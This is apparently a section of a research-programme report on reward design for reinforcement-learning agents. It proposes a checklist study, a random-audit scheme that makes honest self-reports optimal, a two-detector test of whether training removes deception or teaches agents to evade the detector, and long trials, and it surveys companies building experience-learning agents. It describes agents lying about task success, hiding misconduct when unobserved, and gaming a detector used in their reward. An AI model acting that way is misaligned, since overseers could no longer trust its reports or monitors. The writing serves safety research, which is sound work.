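*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes each of 14 published methods in a short file that lists the method's choices. Its researchers could not guarantee that all their copies of the methods matched the originals, because some papers had not released their code and some of the language models the methods used were no longer available. Conferences could require a similar file with each submission. The requirement would be working if outside teams could reproduce a method's published behaviour from its file alone.

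### A first study: does a checklist help?

Booth and colleagues called it urgent to develop specific guidance for reward design. Their study of 30 experts, 53% of whom wrote rewards that failed to encode a simple task, provides a ready-made way to test such guidance, and its code and data are public. A follow-up could work like this:

1. Recruit 94 people with similar experience to the original participants. Divide them at random into two groups of 47, with doctoral students and undergraduates spread evenly.
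2. Give everyone an hour with Hungry Thirsty on the 4 × 4 grid. One group gets a one-page checklist and the other gets a page of general advice, so both spend the same time reading.
3. Compute the best policy under each submitted reward, with food and water as far apart as possible. The reward fails if this policy feeds the agent less well than the best policy under the true objective.
4. Compare the two failure rates.

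The checklist could cover the total reward for a good episode in the hardest layout, the total an agent could earn without doing the task, and whether any reward for an intermediate step is worth collecting forever. These calculations would have exposed the reward that kept the agent at the water in the original study.

The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

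where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With failure rates of 0.53 and 0.25, n is 46.4, which rounds up to 47. A more cautious version of the formula gives 54. If 25 of the 47 people without the checklist failed, 15 or fewer failures with it would be a statistically significant improvement.

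Smaller effects need many more people:

| Failure rate without the checklist | Failure rate with it | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 15% | 24 |
| 53% | 25% | 47 |
| 53% | 35% | 119 |
| 40% | 25% | 152 |

The last row matters because the 53% comes from only 30 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%. The organisers could look at the overall failure rate halfway through, without separating the groups, and recruit more people if necessary.

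Paying 94 participants at the original rates, $40 each plus another $10 for each of the ten best, would cost $3,860. Recruiting that many experts would probably be harder than covering this cost.

A checklist based on known mistakes in Hungry Thirsty might help only with Hungry Thirsty. Each participant should therefore also attempt a second task that the checklist's writers have not seen. If the checklist reduces failures on both tasks, laboratories would have good reason to adopt it. If it doesn't, researchers should next try a tool that shows designers what their draft reward encourages. Booth and colleagues cite one by He and Dragan (2021), which finds environments where a reward leads to the wrong behaviour.

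### A family of rewards with a safe member

Better tests help only if there is a good reward to find. When a reader suggested that computers could search for rewards in simulated worlds with many agents, Byrnes agreed that some settings would have to come from trial and error. But he repeated, as he had argued against Silver and Sutton's proposal, that no search helps if every reward it can choose is dangerous. He wants theory to first identify a family of rewards with at least one good member.

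The agent that reports on its own tasks is an example of what such theory might look like. Suppose nobody will check a task, and the agent knows this. The reward can then depend only on the report, with a claim of success earning c and an admission of failure earning w.

- If c is greater than w, the agent does best to claim success even when it has failed.
- If w is greater than c, it does best to report failure even when it has succeeded.
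- If they are equal, it has no reason to prefer the truth.

No choice of c and w makes honest reporting the best policy, so the designer has to change the family of reward functions, for example by adding random checks. If people check 10% of tasks and an undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, honesty becomes the best policy once the penalty for a detected lie exceeds 9. This works only while the agent can't tell which tasks people will check.

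Theorists have exact results on which goals rewards can express and which proxies are hackable, but these results don't identify a reward that would make a capable agent care about people. A first step would be to build a toy world in which a planning agent can hide its misconduct, and to find a reward that provably makes good conduct the agent's best policy even when it knows nobody is watching.

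### Readings of the agent's internal state

A reward that depended on whether the agent intended to deceive could avoid the problem of unchecked reports, but it would require reading the agent's internal state. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, Byrnes lists four obstacles to doing this. Some of what an agent learns may be hard to describe, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charismatic. There may be millions of learned concepts to examine. The agent keeps learning, so an interpretation can go out of date. And a company that keeps pausing its agent to check may lose to a competitor that doesn't. He supports research on reading internal states as one part of a plan, but warns against relying on it alone.

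An experiment could test whether training removes deception or hides it. Researchers would build two deception detectors by different methods and use only one in the reward. Suppose both flag 20% of the agent's plans before training, and the one used in the reward flags 1% afterwards. If the other detector also flags about 1%, the agent has probably become less deceptive, but if it still flags 20%, the agent has probably learned to evade the detector used in training.

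The two detectors might miss the same cases, so the researchers should also test them on agents they have trained to deceive. Success would mean that the detectors' readings fell together and stayed low after the agent had learned much more.

### Data on the brain's innate drives

Byrnes thinks the field of reward design still lacks the theoretical language to explain how human social instincts work. His own theory of sympathy needs experimental data, particularly maps of which brain cells connect to which. In rodents, researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting, sociability and aggression. Mapping the connections in the hypothalamus and brainstem would help show where these cells get their input.

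More data could also help settle whether the cortex starts out knowing anything about people. Byrnes believes it learns from scratch, but evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think evolution built in specialised mental abilities. If Pinker is right, copying the brain's rewards into a machine that started without those abilities might not reproduce human kindness.

A reward designer would benefit most from a description of a circuit precise enough to program. The programmed reward should then produce a known animal behaviour without rewarding that behaviour directly. For example, simulated rats might free a trapped companion only when they were friendly towards it, as real rats do.

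### Trials in a changed setting

Trained agents are usually tested soon after training, but future agents may keep learning for years. Byrnes compares their early training to childhood. Parents can often shape a child's behaviour at home, but once the child has grown up and moved to a distant city, they may find that other habits suit them better. He argues that an agent's lasting behaviour will depend much more on its reward function and the real world than on its early training.

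Researchers could test whether the effects of early training last by giving two groups of agents the same reward and training them in different simulated towns, one strictly supervised and one not. Both groups would then move to the same new town and keep learning there without supervision. If Byrnes is right, their behaviour should become more alike over time. If the strictly supervised agents continued to behave better, early training would deserve more of the programme's money.

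A safe reward should keep misconduct low long after agents move to a new setting. Testing this would require many trials, because even 300 without misconduct rule out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. The trials should also give agents real opportunities to misbehave unnoticed.

### Who works on this now

Byrnes calls the field tiny. He gives reward function design four stars out of five as a research priority, and five when the work aims narrowly at making AI safe. Researchers in industry and universities work on the more practical questions. Booth and colleagues came from Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin, MIT, Google Research and Sony AI. Researchers from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh produced the 2026 comparison of automatic methods.

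Papers on automatic reward design mostly appear at general AI conferences or at workshops on related subjects. The Reinforcement Learning Conference published at least two in 2026, one on the Reward Design Agent and one on a system that designs both what an agent observes and its reward.

Much larger sums are going to companies that plan to build agents that learn from experience. David Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* (2026) reports that the British government's Sovereign AI Fund contributed $20 million and that the company had published no papers, benchmarks or demonstrations.

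Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Junhyuk Oh, formerly of DeepMind, will run reinforcement learning at the company. In 2018, Oh, Zeyu Zheng and Satinder Singh published a method for an agent to learn an intrinsic reward alongside its policy. The company confirmed the new appointments in September but declined to comment further.

Ineffable has said little about how it will choose rewards. In 2025, Silver and Sutton proposed combining real-world measurements with user feedback, but the company has not publicly committed to that design. Silver told WIRED (*The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, April 2026) that the company would train agents in simulations, which he declined to describe in detail. He argued that this would help with safety because researchers could see how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones.

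Watching agents in simulations is a sensible way to find early mistakes, but it is still the usual cycle of training, watching and editing. It would not reveal the motives of an agent that knew it was in a simulation.

The choice of reward may matter more at Ineffable than at companies that build language models. Writing for the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Huang and Lin say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that Ineffable's agent will use no pre-training and no imitation of people. Ravi Mhatre, whose firm Lightspeed also invested, told WIRED that depending less on human behaviour may make the system easier to align. But Byrnes credits imitation with giving language models many of their human dispositions. An agent that starts without those dispositions would have to get any concern for people from its reward and its experience.

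Other new companies have similar aims. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent must keep updating what it knows. If they are right, good behaviour in Ineffable's simulations would be weaker evidence of how its agents would behave elsewhere. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, founded Core Automation and also considers continuous learning essential.

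Investors in these companies could ask them to describe in writing the reward they plan to use and the evidence that would lead them to change it. The British government could ask the same of Ineffable, since it has put public money into the company.

### Objections to a separate field

Some critics doubt that the reward is the right thing to work on, because the results of inoculation prompting suggest that it is only one of several influences on an agent. Byrnes replies with the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to plan. If its reward were always zero, it would produce random outputs forever and would never start pursuing a goal such as justice. The example shows that such an agent needs a reward, but not that the reward matters more than the other influences.

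The objection that reward may matter less than other influences on an agent's behaviour is strongest for language models, which learn a great deal before they receive any reward. A programme could measure how much each influence matters by varying the reward, the pre-training and the environment separately in the same experiment. If the reward turned out to matter least, funders should support research on pre-training and environments instead.

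Another objection is that better rewards also make agents more capable, as when Eureka's rewards taught a simulated hand to spin a pen. Companies have strong commercial reasons to improve such rewards without outside help. Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to keep producing impressive demonstrations and profits for quite a while even if nobody makes progress on safety. A funder can therefore add most by supporting work that companies might neglect, such as reporting rules and long trials of how agents behave.

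That reply is weaker for research on the brain, because an account of how innate drives help children learn could also help developers build more powerful agents. Funders could require grant holders to assess this risk before they publish.

A separate field might also duplicate what language model developers already do with reward models and rubrics. But most of the programme needs no new departments or journals. Existing conferences could adopt reporting rules, and engineers and safety researchers could share test tasks. Dedicated funding matters more for the questions about motives, because ordinary product development gives few people a reason to study them.

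Finally, there may be no safe reward to find. Byrnes says this would also be good to know, since it would give developers and governments a reason to avoid this kind of agent or to look for another way to control it. Years of failed attempts would not prove that no safe reward exists. Theorists are more likely to rule out one family of rewards at a time, under stated assumptions, as in the example of unchecked reports. Even a limited result could save a company years of adjusting rewards that cannot work.
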